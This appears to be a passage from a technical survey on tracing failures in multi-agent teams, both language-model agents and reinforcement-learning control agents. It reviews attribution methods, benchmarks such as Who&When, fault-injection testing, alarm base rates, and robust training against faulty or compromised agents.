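Shares can also reflect what agents are capable of rather than what they did wrong. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two vehicles that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. Both would have failed to stop, and still crashed, with a probability of 0.12. The vehicles share responsibility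 for the remaining 0.88, with 0.64 assigned to the first and 0.24 to the second. They made the same mistake, but the first is held more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) also objects that Shapley values don't give agents an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, an alternative measure, can assign agents too much blame. Engineers can still use shares to describe how a failure developed, but both problems are good reasons not to rank suspects by share alone.

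### Dividing an extreme event among earlier actions

A method from January 2026 gives a share to every action instead of every agent. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to simulations in which language models play the members of an economy, a financial market and a social network. They define a risk measure for each simulation, such as the volatility of inflation, and count an extreme event when the risk crosses a threshold. Their method then works as follows:

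1. Replace every action in the run with a safe one. In the market, for example, the safe action is to hold one's current investments.
2. Put the recorded actions in a random order.
3. Restore them one at a time in that order, rerun the simulation each time and note how much the risk changes.
4. Repeat this with many random orders and average each action's changes.

Adding up the shares by agent or by time step shows who contributed most and when. In the economy, the actions that built up most of the risk came early, with an average of 46% to 79% of the run remaining, depending on the language model. In the social network, the risk built up just before the event. A five-step traceback window, like the one Shefin and colleagues used, could miss a cause as early as those in the economy.

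To check the sampling, Tang and colleagues used small runs with four agents and five steps, where they could calculate the exact shares from about a million combinations of actions. They compared the sampled shares with the exact ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shares have the same proportions. The average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 with 10 random orders and was at least 0.99 with 1,000.

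They also replaced the three or ten actions that had the highest shares and measured how much the risk changed. Their method gave the largest reduction in 24 of 30 comparisons with four alternatives, one of which chose actions at random. In the market simulation with GPT-4o mini, replacing ten actions lowered the risk by 60%, compared with 22% for the next best method. The results were less convincing in other settings, such as the economy with Qwen-Plus, where replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%, although the alternatives raised it more.

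This test doesn't show that the method finds the source of a failure, because the simulations had no known faulty agent and the test uses the same kind of replay as the method. The replay forces every recorded action that remains in the run, even if the agent would no longer choose it. A teammate's reaction to a fault therefore counts as a separate contribution, like B's in the gridlock example. For a trained team, it would be better to use each policy's healthy action as the safe action and let the agents respond.

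### The number of replays

The compute needed for replay depends mostly on how many combinations of changes the investigator tests. The table gives the number of reruns for $n$ agents and $T$ steps, assuming that each action has one possible replacement and that the random draws are known.

| What the investigator calculates | Reruns | 3 agents, 25 steps | 5 agents, 25 steps | 100 agents, 100 steps |
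|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of correcting each agent throughout | $n$ | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| Effect of correcting each action | $nT$ | 75 | 125 | 10,000 |
| Exact Shapley shares for agents | $2^n$ | 8 | 32 | About $10^{30}$ |
| Shapley shares for actions, 1,000 random orders | $1{,}000\,nT$ | 75,000 | 125,000 | 10 million |

If the random draws are unknown and the investigator averages over 100 samples, every figure is 100 times as large. When single actions are corrected, each rerun can start at the corrected step, so the 75 reruns for the three-agent team take only 975 simulated steps, the equivalent of 39 full episodes.

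Sampling makes it feasible to compute Shapley shares for larger teams. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to an algorithm whose number of evaluations grows in proportion to $n(\log n)^2$ instead of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of agents. They also suggest grouping neighbouring time steps when an episode is long. The agents' computation can affect the running time as much as the number of reruns does. In the grid world, the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to sample an episode, and the two trained actors took the rest.

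If the log contains each agent's correct inputs, an investigator needs to correct only the actions that differ from the policy's output for those inputs. The five-agent episode discussed earlier would have at most four such actions. Rerunning the episode once with all of them corrected would show whether the attack caused the failure.

When the log is less complete, the detector and the traceback can supply a shortlist of suspects. With two suspects and a window of five steps, there are 10 single corrections to test instead of 125, and exact shares for the two agents take four reruns instead of 32. The shortlist may leave out the source, so the investigator can begin by correcting all the suspects at once. If the team still fails, the shortlist or the window is probably too narrow, or the failure doesn't come from a faulty agent.

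## Attribution in teams of language models

Most research on which agent started a failure is about teams of language models. Each agent is a language model instructed to perform a role, such as planning the work, browsing the web or writing code. When the team gets a task wrong, investigators look for the decisive step, as defined earlier, and the agent that acted at that step. The first visible error can be misleading here too. For example, a coding agent may report an error because a browsing agent fetched the wrong file several steps earlier.

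Language models in a team usually take turns and write to each other in plain language. Their log, unlike that of a learned control team, is therefore a readable record of their instructions, actions and often their reasons. An investigator can see from it that an agent opened the wrong file, without a deviation score or a critic.

### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025 along with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 teams. An algorithm designed 126 of these teams, and each has one log of at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that may require searching the web or reading files.

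Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling one agent and one step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. They tried giving it the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the Magentic-One logs, step accuracy was at most 9% with any single method, compared with 4% for random guessing, and it fell to nearly zero on the longest logs.

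Naming the step is harder than naming the agent, partly because one agent may act dozens of times. When given a whole Magentic-One log at once, GPT-4o named the exact step in about 4% of cases but came within five steps of it in 43%.

The low accuracy was also partly due to the prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on these logs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the experts' labelling instructions.

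### Reading the log with a model

A language model reading a log can mistake a later effect of an error for its source. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which a Magentic-One team had to find a figure from a University of Leicester paper. At step 3, the team searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results. At step 11, an agent tried to read a file and got a "file not found" error. The model reading the log attributed the failure to step 11, probably because the word "error" stood out.

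Reading one step at a time has the opposite weakness, because the model stops at the first mistake it finds, even if the team later corrects it.

Xia and colleagues have one model propose which agent started the failure and at which step. Several other models then re-examine the log and give their own answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The method selects the answer with the highest total confidence, then trains the first model on the results. Because the reviewers see the first answer before giving theirs, they may repeat its mistake.

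### Comparing repeated runs

Ge and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, which actions tend to accompany failure. Their method, FAMAS, adapts spectrum analysis, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary software. It runs the failed task 20 more times, uses a language model to group actions that mean the same thing, and counts how often each action occurs in failed and successful runs. The basic score is

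$$K = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_f}{n_f} + \frac{a_f}{a_f + a_s}\right),$$

where $n_f$ is the number of failed runs, and $a_f$ and $a_s$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action. The score is high for an action that occurs in most failures and few successes.

Suppose 12 of the 21 runs fail. A bad search leads to a calculation based on the wrong page, except in one run, where the team notices and searches again.

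| Action | Failed runs containing it | Successful runs containing it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing up a plan | 12 | 9 | 0.79 |
| Bad search | 10 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Calculation from the wrong page | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |

The score correctly ranks planning last but places the calculation above the search that caused it. An effect that always accompanies failure can rank above its cause, even when the two come from different agents.

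The full formula also gives extra weight to actions that recur in the original failed log. With the published settings, this factor is 7.6 for an action that occurs twice and 1 for an action that occurs once. This helps to find the original mistake when the team repeats it, as in the Leicester task, where the team searched badly again at step 21. However, a repeated symptom would get just as much extra weight. Together with three other adjustments, the extra weight raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 24% to 41%.

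FAMAS requires the correct answer to the task to determine which runs succeeded. It is also slow, averaging 105 minutes per failure.

### Building a causal graph

A log lists steps in order but doesn't directly show which steps depended on which. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, reconstruct these links with a method called CHIEF:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
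2. It draws arrows where one step used another's output.
3. It writes down what each subtask should have achieved, then works backwards from the end to find subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
4. It checks whether each suspicious step began with good inputs.

CHIEF's last check handles errors that surface in a different agent from the one that caused them. If a step had valid inputs and a wrong output, that step is the source. If its inputs were already wrong, the method follows the arrows back to where the information first became corrupted. It rules out errors that the team later corrected.

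When a team gets stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps issuing the same instruction despite the errors. If the planner tries new approaches but another agent still fails to carry them out, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent.

On the Magentic-One logs, with the correct answer available, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. Adding steps 3 and 4 raised step accuracy to 29% and agent accuracy to 78%. Wang and colleagues warn that a false arrow in the graph can affect the final diagnosis.

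*DCFA* also builds a graph, but it tests each suspect step by correcting the log up to that step, keeping the later steps as recorded, and asking a model to estimate the outcome. Because the later steps stay fixed, a good correction can look useless, as in the frozen-action replay of Simple Spread.

### Correcting a step and running the rest again

Other methods rerun the team. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns to create training data. A language model that has the log and the correct answer suggests a small correction to the first step, and the team continues from there. If the team still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction makes the team succeed becomes the label. *AgenTracer* also corrupts steps in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail.

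This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which were used to train a small model to find the step that started a failure from the log alone. In one example, a browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but evidence of the error appeared only at step 11. The trained model identified step 2, while the untrained version attributed the failure to a coding agent at step 6.

Testing the steps in order favours early sources over late symptoms, but it can favour early steps too much. The model that suggests corrections has the correct answer. Although it is instructed not to reveal the whole solution, a hint at a harmless early step could rescue the task, and that step would then be wrongly identified as the source of the failure.

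DoVer focuses more on repairing the failure than on finding a single cause. It splits a log into separate attempts wherever the team made a new plan, and suggests a likely mistake in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at the suspected mistake and reruns the team from there three times. Between 17.6% and 27.5% of these reruns succeeded in three sets of web and file tasks, and 49% succeeded in a set of maths problems.

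Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspected mistakes in the web and file tasks. The reruns confirmed 49 of them, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 tests were inconclusive, often because an agent didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the browsing agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page.

A successful edit shows where a failure can be repaired, which may not be where the error began. DoVer changes only the coordinating agent's messages, so its edits may compensate for a browsing agent's fault by giving clearer instructions.

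*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the same agent choose again at the suspected step, reruns the later steps and measures how the range of outcomes changes, so it doesn't need a corrected action.

### The best results of 2026

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in October 2026, reports the highest step accuracy on the full benchmark when the correct answers are not provided. Its method, EMFA, traces how information reached the final error and labels each step as a source, a carrier or a symptom. It looks for repetitive loops separately. A model then picks from at most four candidates by judging which one, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. EMFA does this without rerunning the task.

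The same month, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models using only a prompt. The reported percentages are consistent with a subset of 28 Magentic-One logs and 63 logs from the other teams, about half the benchmark. The table gives step accuracy, with agent accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Magentic-One logs | Other logs |
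|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.2% (12.0%) | 19.1% (29.1%) |
| GPT-4o, whole log, 2025 | 3.5% (53.4%) | 13.5% (51.1%) |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% (63.8%) | 37.3% (63.7%) |
| CHIEF | 29.3% (72.4%) | 45.6% (68.8%) |
| EMFA | 32.8% (74.1%) | 50.0% (66.7%) |
| CHIEF, with correct answers | 29.3% (77.6%) | 52.0% (76.8%) |
| FAMAS, with correct answers | 41.4% (62.1%) | 23.8% (55.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only, subset | 39.3% (78.6%) | 46.0% (61.9%) |
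| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only, subset | 35.7% (67.9%) | 52.4% (65.1%) |

EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the Magentic-One logs is two logs out of 58. The two methods also used different language models. EMFA ran on GPT-4o, and with three other models its step accuracy on the remaining logs fell to about 40%, below CHIEF's. Tracing how errors spread does seem to matter, because step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs fell to 1.7% when the researchers removed that part of EMFA and kept only the search for loops.

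Newer models with a simple prompt do about as well as EMFA, so better models may account for much of the progress since 2025. The subset is too small to rank them because one Magentic-One log changes the result by 3.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that models contain more information about the mistake than their answers reveal. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models. For Qwen 7B, it found the mistaken step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But they trained the classifier on labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where in a log the labelled step usually is. Position does seem informative, since *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses it in a fast scoring method that generates no text.

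### When experts name different steps

All these scores assume that each log has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, from March 2026, tested that assumption by having three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two experts marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

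These figures imply that if one expert marks a step, the chance that a particular colleague also marked it is about 48%. This suggests that a method with 50% step accuracy may be closer to human performance than it sounds, although 48% isn't a strict ceiling for Who&When, because its experts chose one step per log and discussed the doubtful cases.

Who&When has the same problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of its Magentic-One logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of these contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In five, the fault lay between two agents, as when the coordinator told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some logs had more than one problem.)

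GPT-5 named the labelled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others. Single-answer accuracy therefore reflects both how well a method diagnoses failures and how often its answer happens to match the labellers' choice.

The March 2026 paper instead scores how well a method ranks steps by the number of experts who marked them, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One logs, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on logs from automatically designed teams, where random rankings scored 0.31. GPT-5 still missed almost half of the steps whose labels seemed certain, so the paper goes too far in concluding that earlier benchmarks, not the models, were responsible for the poor results.

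### What carries over to learned control teams

CHIEF's distinction between good and bad inputs carries over best to multi-agent reinforcement learning. It is the same idea as checking whether an agent's action is unusual given its observations. This check is easier for a learned control team, because its trained policies define what a healthy agent would do. Language-model agents often make ordinary mistakes while working as designed, so someone has to judge what the right action would have been.

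Rerunning also takes much less computation in a simulator, where 20 episodes of Simple Spread take only 500 steps. However, to use spectrum analysis, an investigator would have to group actions by situation, as Murimi does with traffic, because "move left" occurs in nearly every episode. The fault also has to recur in the reruns. A language-model team may repeat a mistake because the same models get the same instructions, but a brief sensor fault won't return unless the investigator recreates it.

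Reading the log carries over poorly, because a Simple Spread log contains only numbers and moves, with no reasons for a model to examine.

Control agents also act simultaneously, so finding the step where a failure started doesn't identify the agent that started it, and the causal graph has many arrows. With three agents that all observe each other, a 25-step episode has 144 possible arrows from one agent to another between consecutive steps, and there is no text to show which ones mattered.

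Many physical faults are also gradual. Suppose a faulty motor pushes an agent 0.02 units off course at every step and its policy doesn't compensate. After 25 steps the agent is 0.5 units from its landmark, and correcting any single step still leaves it 0.48 units away. No single step is decisive, but correcting the agent throughout the episode would identify it as the source. Wang and colleagues leave open whether CHIEF works when many small errors add up to a failure.

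## Testing an attribution method and acting on its result

Experts often disagree about which step caused a language-model team to fail its task. With a learned control team, a tester can avoid this problem through fault injection, which means causing a known fault in a chosen agent and checking whether the method identifies that agent. How informative the resulting accuracy is depends on which faults the tester injects, when they start and which baselines the method is compared with.

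### Building the test

A reasonable order of work is:

1. Freeze the trained policies and record fault-free episodes. Use one set to choose thresholds and a separate set to measure false alarms.
2. Choose several kinds of fault, such as wrong actions, corrupted observations, bad messages and breakdowns, each at several strengths.
3. Inject each fault into every agent equally often, so that a method can't score well by always naming the same one.
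4. Vary the step at which the fault begins and how long it lasts.
5. Rerun each failed episode without the fault, using the same random draws. If the team still fails, the fault wasn't needed for the failure, and the episode belongs in a separate group.
6. Hold some kinds of fault back until all the thresholds and networks are final, then test on them.
7. Give the same recordings to a few simple rules and compare the results.

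The fault-free set has to be fairly large. Even if a detector raises no false alarms in 300 fault-free episodes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% per episode, at the 95% confidence level.

Tests on continuously running systems also need a gap between faults. In a traffic grid, for example, the queues from one fault should clear before the next one starts. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes a procedure that favoured the earliest anomaly. On one set of recordings, it placed 44% of its onsets at the edge of the 30-minute window, where no injected fault could have begun, compared with 24% without the procedure. The likely reason is that many windows opened while the system was still disturbed by the previous fault.

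Leaving whole kinds of fault out of tuning, then testing on them, shows whether an attribution method's success carries over. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a team's robustness often didn't carry over from one kind of fault to another, and it depended on the training algorithm. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with MAPPO and HAPPO, two other common algorithms, coped better with disturbed observations. A method that works on one of these teams should therefore be retested on the others.

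### Simple rules to beat

Picking an agent at random finds the source a third of the time in a team of three and a fifth of the time in a team of five. Picking the agent with the earliest alarm found it in at least 84% of cases in the experiments by Shefin and colleagues, so a new method with 90% accuracy might be no improvement.

A third rule picks the agent with the largest deviation. It needs well-calibrated scores. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) points out that a signal that barely moved before the failure can get an inflated score afterwards, so the rule would be likely to wrongly pick an agent that normally sits still on its landmark. Picking the agent with the lowest reward makes sense only if agents have individual rewards.

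A tester should run all of these rules, because the best one varies. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (Muhammad, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules on faults in software services, water systems and building ventilation. When every rule ranked the same shortlists of suspects, ranking by largest deviation worked best for software, by earliest onset for a water treatment plant, and by a change of discrete state, such as a valve switching, for ventilation. The discrete-state rule never ranked the true cause first in one of the software systems.

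Their study also shows how injected faults can make a test too easy. In the software benchmarks, each fault pushed the faulty service's own measurements far above normal, and a list of the 15 largest deviations contained the true cause in at least 98% of cases. In the three industrial systems, it did so in only 35% to 64% of cases, and in 43 of the 53 misses the cause's own signal hadn't risen at all. Similarly, a MARL test that only forces terrible actions could overstate the accuracy of a detector that watches actions. Slightly biasing a position sensor would be a fairer test.

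### What to measure

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes, each with one faulty agent. The first alarm flags the faulty agent in 850 episodes and a healthy teammate in 100. In the other 50, the evidence is unclear and the method flags no agent. A traceback then corrects 60 of the 100 wrong alarms but changes 34 of the 850 correct ones to wrong answers.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
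| Source accuracy | Faulty episodes in which the final answer is the source | 876 of 1,000 (87.6%) |
| Correction rate | Wrong first alarms put right | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Overturning rate | Right first alarms changed to a wrong answer | 34 of 850 (4%) |
| Healthy agents accused | Healthy teammates flagged at any time during a faulty episode | 420 flags (0.42 per episode) |
| Delay | Time from the start of the fault to the right name | Within five steps in 700 episodes (70%) |
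| Abstention | Episodes in which the method names nobody | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The correction rate is hard to interpret without the overturning rate. If the first alarm is right with probability $p$, the traceback corrects a share $c$ of the wrong alarms and overturns a share $o$ of the right ones, the final accuracy is

$$p(1-o) + (1-p)c.$$

The traceback helps only if $o$ is below $(1-p)c/p$. In the example this limit is 7.1%, so the traceback still helps at $o$ = 4%. If the first alarm were right 98% of the time, the limit would fall to 1.2%. Shefin and colleagues define a measure that would help here, the share of cases in which the traceback ends at the attacked agent, but they don't report it in their results table.

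Kazari and colleagues average the detection delay over detected faults only, which can be misleading. By this measure, a method that detects 10% of faults immediately and misses the rest scores better than one that detects every fault after five steps. Reporting the share of all faults identified within a fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

Abstention needs a similar safeguard. Leaving out the 50 undecided episodes raises source accuracy from 87.6% to 92.2%, and a method could raise it further by abstaining on every hard case. A tester should report both figures and include episodes with two faulty agents or none, where naming a single agent would be wrong.

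A method can also return a short ranked list, which Muhammad and colleagues recommend over a single answer. They split accuracy into how often the list contains the cause and, when it does, how often the method ranks the cause first. An engineer can use these two rates to see what to improve. If the cause is missing from the list, a better ranking can't help, and replaying the candidates one by one will rule them all out.

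### Why a detection AUC answers another question

A monitor for a five-agent team might flag no agents in healthy episodes and all five whenever one is faulty. It would separate faulty episodes from healthy ones perfectly, so its AUC would be 1, but it would wrongly flag four healthy agents in every faulty episode.

The main tests by Kazari and colleagues would not expose such a monitor. Their detector could still find the source well, because each observer judges each teammate separately. They also mention a stricter rule that flags an agent only when several observers agree, which might keep healthy agents from being wrongly flagged.

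Murimi's AUC evaluates the ranking of individual agents, which is closer to the problem, but the number of agents that BARD-MARL flags depends on the share assumed faulty in advance. If an operator sets that share at 10% for 100 junctions when only two are faulty, BARD-MARL flags ten, and at least eight of them are healthy even if the ranking is perfect.

### How many alarms name the right agent

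Most faults are rare, so a large share of alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a team runs 10,000 episodes and 2% of them contain a fault. The detector raises an alarm in 95% of the faulty episodes and 1% of the healthy ones. When it detects a fault, the attribution method names the correct source 92.8% of the time, which is the combined accuracy Shefin and colleagues report for their five-agent MADDPG team.

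- Of the 200 faulty episodes, 190 trigger an alarm, and about 176 of these alarms name the right agent.
- Of the 9,800 healthy episodes, 98 trigger an alarm, and each one accuses a healthy agent.

That makes 288 alarms, of which 61% name the right agent. The result depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Episodes with a fault | Alarms | Alarms naming the right agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 119 | 15% |
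| 2% | 288 | 61% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 89% |

This problem doesn't show up in a test where every episode contains a fault, or in the AUC, which doesn't depend on how common faults are.

In the 2% case, improving the detector would help more than improving the attribution method. A perfect attribution method would raise the share from 61% to only 66%, because the 98 false alarms would remain. Cutting the detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 88%.

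A second check can have much the same effect. For instance, an engineer could compare the accused agent's recorded actions with those its policy would have chosen. If this check kept 95% of the correct accusations and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, about 179 accusations would remain, and 94% of them would be correct.

### Random faults and damaging faults

Many random faults do little harm, so an alternative is to look for the faults that hurt the team most and test the method on those.

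Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, do this with a training method called MARTA. One learned component, the Switcher, decides at each step whether an agent should fail and which one. Another, the Adversary, controls the failing agent, either at random or to do as much damage as possible. The Switcher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(-R_t - c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{fault at step } t]\right)\right],$$

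where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight, and $c$ is the price of each fault. Because of this price, the Switcher saves its faults for moments when they matter. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at intersections and at the points where vehicles enter or leave.

MARTA is meant to teach the healthy agents to cope with faults. Across five tasks, with three training runs for each, teams trained with QMIX and MARTA earned 9.3% to 114.9% more reward under faults than teams trained with QMIX alone. Triggering the faults at random instead gave much worse results.

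*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the group of agents that would do the most harm by failing together. There are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 agents from 1,000, so nobody can try them all. The method estimates the harm from recordings of the healthy team and builds the group one agent at a time. In 17 of 18 tasks with 50 to 400 agents, it found a more harmful group than any of five alternative methods did. Choosing the best-connected agents was barely better than choosing at random. The most vulnerable agents tended to be in important positions, such as fighters at the front of a battle or taxis near the busy centre of a map.

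Neither study tests attribution, but both suggest how to choose the faults for such a test. A vulnerable agent is one whose failure would do a lot of damage, but it isn't necessarily likely to fail or to have started a given failure. A method that always picked the taxis in the centre would do well on the most damaging faults and badly on ordinary ones.

Damaging faults could make attribution look easier or harder than it usually is. Kazari and colleagues found that large departures from normal are easier to detect. But faults do the most damage when coordination is fragile, and a teammate may then overreact and trigger the first alarm.

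It is therefore better to report accuracy separately for random and damaging faults. An engineer can then weight the results by how often each type of fault is expected in service. Suppose a method finds the source of 95% of forced actions and 70% of sensor faults. A test with equal numbers of each gives an accuracy of 82.5%, but if nine out of ten real faults are in sensors, the engineer should expect 72.5%.

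A team trained with MARTA also needs a new attribution test, even if its tasks haven't changed. Its agents have learned to compensate for each other's faults, so a fault may affect the reward less and the healthy agents' behaviour more.

### Acting on the name

Once a method has named an agent, an operator can isolate it, replace it or retrain it. Suppose removing the true source gains the team $G$ and removing a healthy agent costs it $L$. If the name is right with probability $p$, removal pays on average when

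$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

With the 61% from the base-rate example, removal is worthwhile only if $L$ is less than about 1.6 times $G$. The harm is greater if a fault is present but the method names the wrong agent, because the team then loses a healthy member and keeps the faulty one.

Isolating the right agent can also make things worse. In the earlier Simple Spread example, with three landmarks in a row one unit apart, a brief fault left the team with a final reward of −0.5. Two agents can't do better than −1, so isolating the source would have left the team with a lower reward than the fault did. Isolation makes more sense when the team is large enough to do the task without the faulty agent, or when that agent gets in the others' way.

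A replacement avoids this loss, but it has to replace the part that failed. A spare robot with the same policy solves the problem if the original had a broken motor, but not if the original was acting on bad messages from a teammate, since the spare will receive them too. Likewise, a broken camera is no reason to retrain a policy that responds correctly to its inputs. Retraining the teammates may be more useful if they reacted badly to the fault, like the vehicle that swerved without checking the next lane.

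Sometimes the best response is to wait. Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness, how well a team performs during a disturbance, from resilience, how well it recovers afterwards. They measure resilience by starting an episode from the disturbed state and adding no further disturbance. In their experiments, the two were only weakly related under severe disturbances, so an operator can't infer one from the other. A team that recovers well may need no help after a brief fault, but a lasting fault still requires action if the team isn't robust to it.

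The response needs a separate test from attribution, as Murimi's experiments showed when cutting links caused harm. With a simulator, a tester can replay each faulty episode four times with the same random draws, once doing nothing, once acting on the method's answer, once acting on the true source and once acting on a random healthy agent. If acting on the true source doesn't beat doing nothing, the problem is the response, and better attribution won't fix it.

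### Teams that never identify the faulty agent

If identifying the faulty agent is unreliable and acting on that identification is risky, an engineer might prefer a team that performs well whichever agent is faulty. MARTA is one way to train such a team. Li and colleagues also improved robustness by an average of 35% and resilience by 60% by tuning ordinary training settings such as learning rates.

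*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) gives this approach a theoretical basis. A central controller plans an action for every agent, but an unknown, fixed group of compromised agents can see the plan and replace their own actions. Besides its own plan, the controller sees the reward and the next state, but it never learns which agents are compromised or what they actually did.

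Let $W(\pi)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ guarantees whatever the compromised agents do, and let $v^\star$ be the best possible guarantee. Sun and Wang bound the expected total shortfall over $K$ episodes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(v^\star - W(\pi_k)\right)\right] \lesssim H^2 S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The first term grows more slowly than $K$, so its share per episode shrinks towards zero. The response gap $D_K$ is the difference between what the team actually earned and what it would have earned against the worst attack on the same policies.

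Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can always stop the response gap from continuing to grow. Suppose a compromised agent has behaved well so far, and the team earns full reward with either of two plans. One of the plans would fail if the agent turned hostile, but the team can't tell which, because its records so far would be the same in either case.

The bound is also far from practical for now. A task with 25 steps, 100 states and three agents with five actions each has 125 joint actions. For this task, even without the constants and logarithms, the first term guarantees an average shortfall below 10% of the maximum reward only after about 78 billion episodes. Learning may be much faster than this worst case, but the method also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient algorithm.

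An engineer may well want both robustness and attribution, because they serve different purposes. A robust team can limit the damage during a fault, when there may be no time to investigate. But $v^\star$ is the best guarantee with the compromised agents still in the team, and it may be well below what a healthy team could earn. The guarantee also assumes that the compromised group stays the same, whereas a real team left unrepaired may develop a second fault.

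Engineers have to identify a faulty agent to repair it, even if the other agents can work around the fault. For example, if one of 100 traffic lights has a jammed relay, a robust network might route cars around it indefinitely. An engineer who checked the junctions in random order would need about 50 visits on average to find the relay. With a shortlist of five that contained the faulty junction, the engineer would need at most five.
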